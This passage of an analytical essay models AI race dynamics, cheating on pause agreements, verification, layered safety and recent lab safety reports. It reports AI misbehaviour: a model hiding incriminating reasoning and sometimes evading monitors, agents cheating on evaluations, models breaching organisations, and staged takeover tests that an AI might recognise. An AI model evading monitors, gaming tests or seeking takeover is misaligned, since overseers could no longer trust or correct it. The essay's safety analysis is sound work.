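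If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, a contest between labs cannot explain why they would spend exactly half of their computing power on research, because they would spend more than half even without a prize. At a risk of 10%, for example, a month of delay removes only 0.63% of hazard, less than the 0.75% that a lab would require to delay even without a prize. When the contest is counted first, its share of the gap falls from 69% at a full-speed risk of 25% to 35% at 15%, and to zero at about 11.8%.

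Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10%. Those are overall estimates, and the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher. Still, a lab whose leaders sincerely believed the full-speed risk was 10% would go at full speed even without a rival, as long as it ignored the harm to others. Labs' speed alone therefore doesn't show whether they are afraid of losing or simply not very afraid of AI. If they are not very afraid of AI, shrinking the prize for winning would do little to slow them, and evidence about the danger might do more.

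The fit also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or if a year's pause would leave a risk above about 49%. Other estimates in use cross both limits. Eli Lifland expects a takeoff of one year when companies race, and his 55% for American safety rules, applied to a pause, would be too high for the model. The model still predicts racing in a shorter takeoff if Gan keeps the strength of the contest fixed. Labs in a 12-month takeoff then race even harder, at 95% research, and removing the contest still closes about nine tenths of the gap. The claim that competition speeds labs up is therefore more secure than any particular percentage.

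### When danger ends a race

One would expect racing firms to stop out of self-interest if the race became dangerous enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms would do so. Each firm cares only about its own profits and can change its speed at any time, from a full pause to a maximum of 1. The level of capability that people know how to handle safely rises at a speed $g$, which is less than 1. There is no danger unless the more advanced firm exceeds that level, in which case both firms risk a catastrophe that would permanently end their profits.

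Each firm's profit grows at a rate $\alpha$ with its own progress and shrinks at a rate $\beta$ with its rival's. If both race instead of keeping to the safe pace, their profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. If only one slows down, it gives up growth of $(1-g)\alpha$. These two quantities divide the possible hazards into three ranges:

| Average hazard from racing | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | The firms race, and no promise to keep to the safe pace would hold |
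| Between the two | Racing and keeping to the safe pace are both stable |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Keeping to the safe pace is stable, and racing at all times isn't |

With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and safety progressing at half the firms' top speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety progresses at 90% of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms sacrifice less by going slowly. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain in this model. In Gan's model, where labs choose one pace for the whole takeoff and have no safe level to wait for, it makes them speed up.

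In the middle range, both firms would prefer the safe pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. In the top range, the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. But if the firms have already gone far beyond what people can handle safely, safety would take so long to catch up that the leader prefers to keep racing and accept the danger. High risk is therefore much more effective at preventing a race than at ending one that is well under way.

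Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing to build AGI even though the danger gives reaching it a negative expected value for the winner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 1 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −4 to every firm, and the probability of catastrophe is 30% whoever wins. Winning is then worth $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 4 = -0.5$, so every firm would rather that nobody built AGI. But if a rival wins, the firm gets $-0.3 \times 4 = -1.2$, so it races to avoid losing. They think this helps to explain why AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in development. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan starts from the same puzzle about countries, asking why the United States and China are speeding up investment despite acknowledging that AGI could fail catastrophically.

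The two results differ because slowing down has a different effect in each case. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most advanced system, so a leader that slows down makes everyone safer until its rival catches up. In the invented example, a firm that drops out changes only who might cause the catastrophe. Several labs at about the same level are closer to the second case, because if the leader slows down, another lab soon has the most advanced system and the danger returns.

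Restraint is also harder when labs can't see what their rivals are doing. AI companies often have more capable models than the ones they sell. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer delay between building a system and revealing it lets a firm gain a larger lead before its rival can respond. In the middle range of hazards, firms can sustain the safe pace only if that delay is short enough. Third-party evaluators working inside the labs, like those Amodei and Altman have promised, could shorten the delay.

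This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams can use it only to make a single decision about how much risk to take. Firms that can keep adjusting their speed can also use it to reward a rival's restraint. The optimistic result is therefore more relevant to labs that develop one model after another, provided they learn what their rivals are doing soon enough to respond.

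How soon competing firms stop developing dangerous AI depends on trust. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that can each stop only once and can't be sure that their rival would ever stop. The danger comes from developing AI, so it ends when both have stopped. If trust is low enough, both firms continue until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster, and somewhat better monitoring can make matters worse. If each firm will learn fairly soon what its rival has decided, each is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping immediately becomes the better choice again only when firms learn of each other's decisions quickly enough.

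## Rivals and secret projects outside an agreement

Firms that quickly learn their rivals' decisions can sometimes stop together, but some developers may never join. A hostile state may refuse to sign an agreement, a government may sign one and run a secret programme, or a rogue lab may move to a country that protects it. Developers who hold back can remove only the danger from their own systems, and their restraint gives the others time to catch up.

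### A rival that never slows down

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign rival to the scenario with an 18-month takeoff and a 75% risk. The rival starts six months behind, always races, and learns about safety half as fast. Gan chose these values as an illustration, not as estimates for the United States and China.

The follower makes progress through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which closes about 11% of the gap in capability each month. When the leader halts, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy, so it needs more than six months to catch up. Let $u$ be the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If its own research runs at a constant speed,

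$$\frac{\text{time to catch up}}{\text{original lag}} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

The AI Futures Project guesses that a follower about six months behind would need roughly 12 months to overtake a leader that paused. The ratio of these times is 2, which requires $u \approx 3.9$. Copying would then supply about 80% of the follower's progress, so better secrecy could gain the leader a lot of time. If ideas spread half as fast, the leader could pause for about 15 months before the follower overtook it.

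Without a foreign rival, the common rule would cut the risk to about 6% if the leading country's labs followed it. But if a foreign rival that starts behind races while they follow the rule, it overtakes them after about 13.6 months, when their own takeoff has more than four years to go. To stay ahead until the end, the leader has to devote at least 0.85% of its computing power to capability research, compared with 0.06% under the rule.

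| Leader's policy | Risk from leader (points) | Risk from follower (points) | Total if the first arrival ends the danger | Total if both takeoffs continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, 50% on research | 67 | 13 | 80% | 99% |
| 2.5% on research | 24 | 33 | 57% | 83% |
| 0.85% on research | 13 | 59 | 72% | 72% |
| 5% on research, 25% on safety | 11 | 31 | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause, with research computing moved to safety | 19 | 10 | 29% | 94% |
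| Ceiling on monthly risk | 49 | 47 | 97% | 99% |
| Older models for AI research | 51 | 36 | 87% | 97% |

The two totals are based on different assumptions about when the danger ends. In the first, it ends everywhere once one country completes its takeoff, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to stop the other country's project. In the second, the losing country continues its project until it completes its own takeoff. The two columns of points split the first total by whose AI causes the catastrophe. Because of rounding, they don't always add up to that total exactly.

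Under the first assumption, the best steady research share for the leader is 2.5%, if it spends the usual 5% on safety and has to keep its lead. Slowing to that pace removes 43 points of the leader's own risk and adds 20 from the follower. Slowing further, to 0.85%, removes another 11 points of the leader's risk but adds another 26 from the follower. Below about 2.5%, the follower's haste therefore adds more risk than the leader's extra care removes.

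The last two policies are worse than having no policy under the first assumption. With no follower, the ceiling lowers the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models lowers it to 68%. But both rules slow the leader mainly towards the end, when its systems are most dangerous. The follower then catches up, and the world has two highly capable and poorly understood systems for longer. This is a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's limit on risk, which works in a similar way, although the group expects American rules to slow China as well.

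If both takeoffs continue regardless, the race carries a 99% risk, and the two rules leave it at 99% and 97%. The rules no longer add danger, because the winner never shuts down the other project and so there is no shutdown for them to delay. The 0.85% policy becomes the best in the table. A slow leader gives the follower less to copy, so the follower takes longer and learns more about safety. The model gives no basis for choosing between the two assumptions. The first requires the winner to be able and willing to shut down another state's project, which could start a war if that state has nuclear weapons.

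Helping the rival with safety is more valuable under the second assumption. A 12-month pause by the leader leaves a 94% risk when the follower learns slowly. The risk falls to 62% if the follower learns as fast as the leader does at full speed, and to 47% if the follower still learns slowly but also gains half of the leader's safety advances.

### Would a government gain by cheating?

A country that has signed an agreement can still decide to break it in secret. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, examine when this would pay. The guarantees are security processors, sealed in with AI chips, that could prove what a chip has done or block forbidden uses. In their model, cooperation is worth 1 to each of two powers. If one of them cheats, the other eventually finds out and both race. Victory in that race is worth $U$, the probability of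 doom is $d$, and the first to cheat wins with probability $p$ if there is no doom. Cheating pays if

$$U(1-d)\,p > 1$$

With a 10% chance of doom and a victory worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation, cheating is worthwhile only if $p$ exceeds $1/(0.9 \times 1.5) = 0.74$. A cheat whom inspectors catch early has little better than an even chance of winning, so the agreement should hold. But if victory is worth twice as much as cooperation, the threshold drops to 0.56.

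If $d$ is above $1 - 1/U$, cheating isn't worth the risk even when victory is certain. This limit is one third when $U$ is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie print the limit as $1/U$, which doesn't follow from their inequality. If victory is worth four times as much as cooperation, their formula gives 25%, but the correct limit is 75%.) At the 75% risk that Eli Lifland gives for a race, cheating would be worthwhile only if victory were worth more than four times as much as cooperation. But governments act on their own estimates of the risk, which may be much lower.

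The model also makes losing to a rival worth 0, the same as doom. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, and that this makes cheating more tempting. If losing is worth $L$, the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{\dfrac{1}{1-d} - L}{U - L}$$

Making defeat less terrible makes cheating more attractive. If the value of losing, $L$, is raised to 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, the chance of winning needed to make cheating worthwhile falls from 0.74 to 0.61. If $L$ is above about 0.72, a cheat needs less than an even chance, and fast detection no longer protects the agreement.

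### Four worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a game in which catastrophe can be worse than defeat. Two states, a front-runner and a laggard, each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced, a figure based on surveys of researchers, and zero if the winner paused. However, pausing makes a state less likely to win. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth $1-W$, so the winner takes everything when $W$ is 1. A catastrophe is a loss of $C$.

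Let $P$ be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and let $\sigma$ measure how uncertain the contest is. A state whose rival pauses does best to pause too if

$$C \geq \frac{W}{0.15}\left(1 - e^{-0.15/\sigma}\right)(1-P) - 1$$

A second formula gives the cost, usually higher, at which it would pause even if the rival raced. Together, the two formulas produce four "worlds". The table applies the formulas to a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty ($W=1$, $\sigma=0.1$).

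| World | What the states do | Cost of catastrophe if evenly matched | Cost if the front-runner has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | Doesn't occur |
| Subversion | The front-runner pauses and the laggard races | Doesn't occur | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

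In Preemption, the states race, as critics of a pause expect. In Trust, a deal could work because each state prefers to pause as long as the other does too. Subversion is the case in which a developer stays outside the agreement. The front-runner is frightened enough to pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. Such a laggard would stop voluntarily only if it saw the gap between defeat and catastrophe as nearly four times the gap between victory and defeat.

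Both thresholds for evenly matched states fall if winning brings a smaller advantage or the contest is less certain. With $\sigma = 0.2$, they are about 0.8 and 2.2. If the risk from racing is 75% instead of 15%, every cost from 0 to about 300 falls in Trust, so a pause is always possible but almost never automatic. The upper limit is so high because, in the model, each precaution a state skips makes it faster.

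Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest and that this is becoming more likely as fear of AI grows. The first claim follows from their model, though their "pause" ends with one state winning the contest safely, so it isn't a permanent ban. The second rests on open letters, polls and summits, which are indirect evidence of what governments would give up. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

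### Is it better to race?

Supporters of racing reply that if the United States holds back, China will build the technology first. A pseudonymous forum writer turned this argument into a simulation that scores outcomes from 0 for extinction to 1 for success by a patient international consortium. It assumes that if both countries race, the chance of extinction is 10% when the United States gets there first and 20% when China does. If the United States holds back, China always gets there first but is more careful, and the chance is 15%. Survival scores 0.95 if the United States wins the race, 0.80 if China wins it, and 0.85 if China develops AI without a race. Overall, racing scores slightly higher than holding back, at 0.754 against 0.722.

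With these inputs, the risk of extinction is about 15% both in a race and under American restraint, because the United States wins a little over half of the simulated races. Racing comes out ahead because the writer assigns a higher value to an American victory. The writer chose these inputs to represent a typical reader, but personally puts the risk much higher, at about 60% overall, mostly from races, and 45% without a race. If the same calculation uses 60% for a race and 45% for restraint, restraint comes out ahead, with a value of about 0.47 compared with 0.35 for racing.

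A commenter objected that China might also slow down if the United States did, and the writer agreed. Even with the original inputs, trying to set up the consortium is better than racing if the attempt has more than about a one-in-eight chance of success.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing isn't in any country's interest, including the likely winner's. They start from the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. They then change the payoffs in three steps. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size.

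| | Neither races (each) | Only one races (racer, other) | Both race (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4, 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4, 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that victory brings dominance | 3 | 3, 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3, 0 | 1 |

The dangers include nuclear war as well as misalignment. AI could make a first strike more tempting by helping a state find its enemy's nuclear submarines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would bring dominance, because a rival slightly behind could steal the leader's models or attack its data centres. They rate AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only the highest level can withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state.

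Their case depends heavily on the last step. Before that step, a country gains nothing by holding back even if it is sure its rival will too, and it loses if the rival races. After it, mutual restraint is the best outcome for both, but racing is still the best response to a rival that races. They take no position on what to do about an opponent that is certain to race regardless, because they think no such opponent exists. Writing in 2025, they didn't believe a real race was under way, and they warned that a country could start one by assuming it was inevitable.

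### How hard is it to hide a project?

Large data centres are hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes satellite images as one independent check on what companies and countries declare. An evader could instead train a model across many small sites connected over the internet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that several detection methods together would make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. The institute has an interest in that conclusion because it is arguing for its own proposed agreement. If scattered sites can work as one, tracking chips from the factory makes more sense than searching for buildings.

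Inspectors can't yet verify everything that happens inside a data centre. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think this could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Governments would need to install special verification hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust to check sensitive information without revealing it. Detailed rules for AI in weapons would be much harder to verify, partly because few armies would let a rival inspect them.

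The record of nuclear inspections is encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) reports that the strongest inspection systems have had no known major failures and caught the few known serious violations. Earlier, weaker systems missed some major violations. However, a perfectly hidden violation wouldn't appear in the record, and governments had time to learn from the weaker systems' mistakes.

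Random checks work much better against large violations than small ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every thousand security devices. If a cheat had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$) of finding at least one. If the cheat had tampered with 100, the chance would be about 10%. Training a new model takes many chips, but copying a powerful model out of the protected system may take only one compromised device.

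A small hidden stock of chips, such as the 1% of computing power that could stay secret under *AI 2040*'s deal, can matter if its owner starts close behind the leader. Gan's follower does its own research only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow, but it still catches a halted leader in a year because it copies so much. By the constant-speed formula, a follower with 1% of the leader's computing power would need about 14 months to catch up, and one with 0.1% would need about 21 months.

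The lower figure may be more relevant to China, because Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China. These catch-up times assume that the secret project can keep copying the leader at the same rate and that its stock of chips doesn't grow. If the stock grew, the project would catch up sooner.

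### How soon inspectors must find a cheat

Gan also works out how good monitoring has to be during a joint pause. In his example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0 and successful cheating 3.2. If inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability $q$, cheating is worth

$$3.2(1-q) + 1.0q$$

This falls below 2.5 when $q$ is more than 32%. A chance of discovery just above that would deter a government that weighs the odds this way, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

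As a pause goes on, inspectors have less time to catch a cheat. Capabilities stay frozen but computing power keeps growing, so a secret project that starts later can move faster. A follower that would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause would need 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors have to look harder to find a secret project in time, which costs more. After 18.9 months, adequate monitoring costs the countries more than they gain from cooperating.

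The agreement holds for at least 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, but never starts if it costs twice as much. If both countries commit to equal safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes safer and the limit moves to 25.5 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so an agreement with it would need cheaper monitoring from the start. *AI 2040*'s pause lasts five years, much longer than any of these periods, though it could last longer if the countries also stopped adding chips.

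The dates come from payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, in which overtaking a paused rival counts as a victory in itself. That may be true if a temporary lead is enough for a military attack, but it isn't true in a race to finish the takeoff. A follower that cheated throughout a 36-month pause would overtake the leader, but the leader would still finish first after restarting.

A higher risk of doom discourages cheating in Aarne and Petrie's model, but extreme danger can weaken deterrence. In Gan's model, countries also have to decide whether to resume development after they catch a cheat. If an open race carries an 80% risk, as in his scenario, the leader would rather stay paused, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, but monitoring becomes too expensive at 10.4 months, so the agreement would work for only about four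 months in between.

### Cheaper algorithms

Better algorithms would make a secret project easier to hide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous project needs 100,000 chips and inspectors reliably notice any secret group of 1,000. If better algorithms halve the number of chips required every year, a project could escape notice after about six and a half years, or after two years if they cut the number by 90% annually. A country could also use a legal stock of older chips, or stay below a computation limit that was safe when negotiators agreed on it.

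Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect sabotage, or the threat of it, to delay a rival's progress but not stop it permanently. They note that the most advanced AI may continue to need large computing clusters, which inspectors could find. But someone breaking the agreement would only need to build a dangerous system, even if a large cluster could produce a more advanced one. The number of chips needed for that would keep falling unless the agreement also held back research into algorithms. Much of that research can take place in ordinary offices, where neither satellites nor records of chip sales would reveal it.

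## What safety techniques and developer conduct contribute

Gan's model treats safety knowledge as a single quantity that grows with research and makes every later system safer. A real lab has a set of techniques that each work on only some problems. It may lack the time to apply them properly, and when one fails, it has to decide whether to stop. A forecaster who gives careful developers a lower risk than hurried ones could be assuming that they have better techniques, take more time to apply them, or are more willing to stop when one fails.

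A simple formula keeps them apart. Let $m$ be the chance that a new system would be dangerously misaligned if nobody did anything about it, $q$ the chance that the lab's technique fixes the problem when applied properly, and $a$ the chance that the lab has time to apply it properly. If the system is still misaligned, tests reveal this with probability $d$, and the lab then stops with probability $w$. The risk that it puts a dangerous system into use is

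$$R = m\,(1-qa)\,(1-dw)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs have the same technique and tests, with $m$ at 50%, $q$ at 80% and $d$ at 60%. The careful lab has a 90% chance of having enough time and a 90% chance of stopping when the tests look bad. The hurried lab's chances are 40% and 20%.

| Change | Risk at the careful lab | Risk at the hurried lab |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 30% |
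| The technique works 90% of the time | 4% | 28% |
| Tests reveal 80% of the remaining problems | 4% | 29% |
| Tests reveal nothing | 14% | 34% |
| The hurried lab gets as much time as the careful one | 6% | 12% |
| The hurried lab becomes as willing to stop | 6% | 16% |

The better technique lowers the risk by about two percentage points at either lab, while extra time lowers it by 18 points at the hurried one. Being willing to stop helps only if the tests work. When they reveal nothing, the careful lab's risk more than doubles because it never learns that it should stop.

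### When every layer has to fail

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, apply the same kind of multiplication to humanity as a whole. They describe four layers of protection, any one of which would be enough:

- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, and nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: people build such systems, but the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity.
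- Oversight: some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Destruction here means extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or humans losing the ability to make meaningful choices. It does not include an AI takeover in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of personal freedom. The time window is a few thousand years.

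Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. If $f_i$ is the chance that layer $i$ fails given that the earlier ones have failed,

$$P(\text{destruction}) = f_1 \times f_2 \times f_3 \times f_4$$

If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is $0.5^4$, or 6.25%. The table lists the paper's five imaginary forecasters. The last column shows the risk once extremely powerful AI exists, calculated by multiplying only the chances that alignment and oversight fail.

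| Forecaster | Chance that each layer works, in the order above | Risk of destruction | Risk if someone builds extremely powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 22% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 48% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 66% | 81% |

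The moderate optimist's overall risk estimate is less than a third of the alignment fan's, mostly because they disagree about whether anyone will build such AI. If it is built, they put the risk at 25% and 30% respectively. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that companies keep developing AI, so their figures for competing companies are more comparable to those in the last column.

Cappelen and colleagues' strong optimist rates humanity's chance of survival about three times as high as their pessimist does. They write that the optimist rates survival as 6,561 times likelier, but that figure is the ratio of the pessimist's chance of destruction to the optimist's. They also say that a forecaster who gives each layer a 5 to 25% chance of working should put the risk between 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%.

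Their main conclusion doesn't depend on either number. To put the overall risk below 5%, someone who is 80% sure that science or a ban will prevent extremely powerful AI must still be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work. They think few people have good grounds for such confidence.

They are particularly doubtful about oversight, because small risks accumulate. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 63% over a thousand years, and keeping the total below 5% would require an annual risk of about 0.005%. They also expect developers to use up any safety margin by building more powerful systems. Gan's racing labs similarly speed up when safety research improves, though this cancels only part of the benefit. The accumulation argument is much weaker for estimates that cover a takeoff of a year or two.

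### How hurry defeats several layers at once

The multiplication goes wrong if a forecaster estimates each layer separately and ignores what they have in common. Suppose that developers hurry in half of all futures. In those futures, alignment and oversight each have an 80% chance of failing, because researchers cut short both the training and the checks. In the other futures, each has a 20% chance. Averaged over everything, each layer fails half the time, which suggests a combined risk of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 25\%$. The true figure is

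$$0.5 \times 0.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.34$$

The risk is 34% because the layers tend to fail together. The error from multiplying the averages grows with the number of layers. If four layers all shared this weakness, multiplying the averages would give 6%, but the true risk would be 21%.

Cappelen and colleagues avoid this mistake by asking how likely oversight is to fail given that alignment has already failed. In the example, that probability is 68% instead of 50%, because a failure of alignment is a sign that developers are hurrying. But people who estimate these probabilities may not adjust them that far.

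Removing the hurry would cut the risk from 34% to 4%, while a technique that prevented a quarter of alignment failures in every future would cut it only to about 26%. This is one reason estimates can differ so much between developers with access to the same published research.

Safety layers can also work against each other. In one scenario in *AI Survival Stories*, a safety technique stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Without a visible disaster, nobody bans the research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the technique and destroys humanity. The philosophers suggest preparing to use accidents and near misses to win support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. They admit that the harm done by preventing an accident is hard to estimate.

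### Shlegeris's estimate of 2023

Buck Shlegeris estimated the risk from a plan that combined several techniques, which he presented in a conference talk published as *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it* (2023). The plan was for a company about to build AI powerful enough to transform the world. The company fears that if it does nothing, a less careful rival will cause a disaster, but it can still spend something on safety despite the pressure.

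The developer would train its AI on human judgments and use other AI systems to help people judge more accurately. It would also stage situations in which the AI seemed to have a chance to seize power, to see whether it would try. The developer would train the AI to report suspicious behaviour by other copies of itself, and would keep it out of jobs where one bad decision could be catastrophic, such as controlling nuclear weapons. Shlegeris didn't claim that these measures were guaranteed to work. In principle, a capable AI can recognise a staged situation more easily than people can make one convincing.

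He put the chance of AI takeover at 10 to 20% if labs followed this kind of plan and deployed such AI within ten years. That range is between Greenblatt's later figures for Plans A and C. In the talk itself, he gave an overall probability of doom of about 25%, which he said fluctuated wildly from day to day.

By the time he published the talk, he regretted having presented the plan so calmly. He called a 10 to 20% chance of takeover "objectively unacceptable" and thought no lab should decide on its own to impose it on the world. He had lost sight of this partly because his own estimate used to be much higher, and partly because he spent so much time arguing with far more pessimistic people. He now wanted developers to aim for a risk of about 1%, by spreading the automation of research over a decade instead of a year and by finding much better arguments that their systems were safe. Until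 then, he considered the plan suitable only for a developer in dire circumstances, though he expected labs would probably do something even riskier.

The estimate is useful mainly as history. Shlegeris took some comfort from the behaviour of Bing's chatbot, which seemed too erratic to keep up a long deception or coordinate with other copies. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face shows that later systems can coordinate, but researchers also have more safety techniques now than in 2023.

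### Better fixes and weaker monitoring

One new technique is to let AI systems do alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes agents that searched for ways to train other models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, privacy violations and seeking power. According to Chen, Wen and Kirchner in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and tried again after seeing the score.

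The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed, so a method that raised a model from 60% to 90% on a benchmark closed three quarters of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks so that a method had to improve every one of them to score above zero. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. All ten also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for methods proposed by experienced human researchers. This comparison favors the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the humans had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after a test. The agents' advantage over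 the best human proposal on deception was only about 20%.

Anthropic also gave a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap within 60 hours, close to the released version's 72%. This is encouraging for the kind of handover Greenblatt describes, but Anthropic did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

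Opus 4.8 reviewed about 1,600 records of work by the agents Chen and colleagues describe, and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%). The same model powered the agents, so the reviewer and the agents could share a blind spot. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the review caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to mention its misbehaviour in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

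In the formula, these results raise $q$ for problems that researchers can already measure. Chen and colleagues chose such problems because researchers can use an objective benchmark to check whether a fix has worked. But an AI that behaved well only because it recognised a test could score well and still be dangerous. The experiments therefore can't establish how much hazard a month of safety research removes, which is the biggest gap in Gan's model.

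In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. It can control what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol could, and it is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

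If a model misbehaves half as often but monitors miss twice as large a share of the misbehaviour, the amount that goes undetected stays the same. OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether the two changes cancel out. If the flags depended on reading the model's reasoning, weaker monitoring could explain some of the fall in flags, though Astra also did better in other alignment tests. OpenAI stresses that the evasion appeared mostly when testers asked for it. It has added monitoring to all external use where the model can operate tools, and it concludes that researchers need ways to check alignment that don't rely on written reasoning.

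Competition could weaken this layer across the industry. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Astra uses looped transformers, which let a model do more of its thinking before it writes anything down. If other companies copy and extend the design, humans may eventually be unable to read any of a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to lead work on a common standard, since others might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. Without a standard, a lab that accepted lower performance to keep its models easy to monitor would be at a disadvantage.

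### What the labs did under pressure

It is harder to test whether a lab will stop than whether a technique works. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic explicitly promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

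Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Governments had acted slowly, and the company could not meet some of the strictest requirements alone, such as protecting its models from the most capable state hackers. Its capability thresholds had also turned out to be ambiguous, which makes a promise to stop at them hard to apply. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk of their helping to make weapons is low. But those tests don't show that the risk is high either, and more powerful models are available by the time a long laboratory study is finished.

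The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July adds the argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. In Gan's model of three equal labs, one lab's restraint still lowers the risk, so the argument holds only if rivals are considerably more dangerous than the lab that pauses. Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments", and some of its commitments apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

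Anthropic has paused some work even without the pledge. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations* (2026). On 31 August it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

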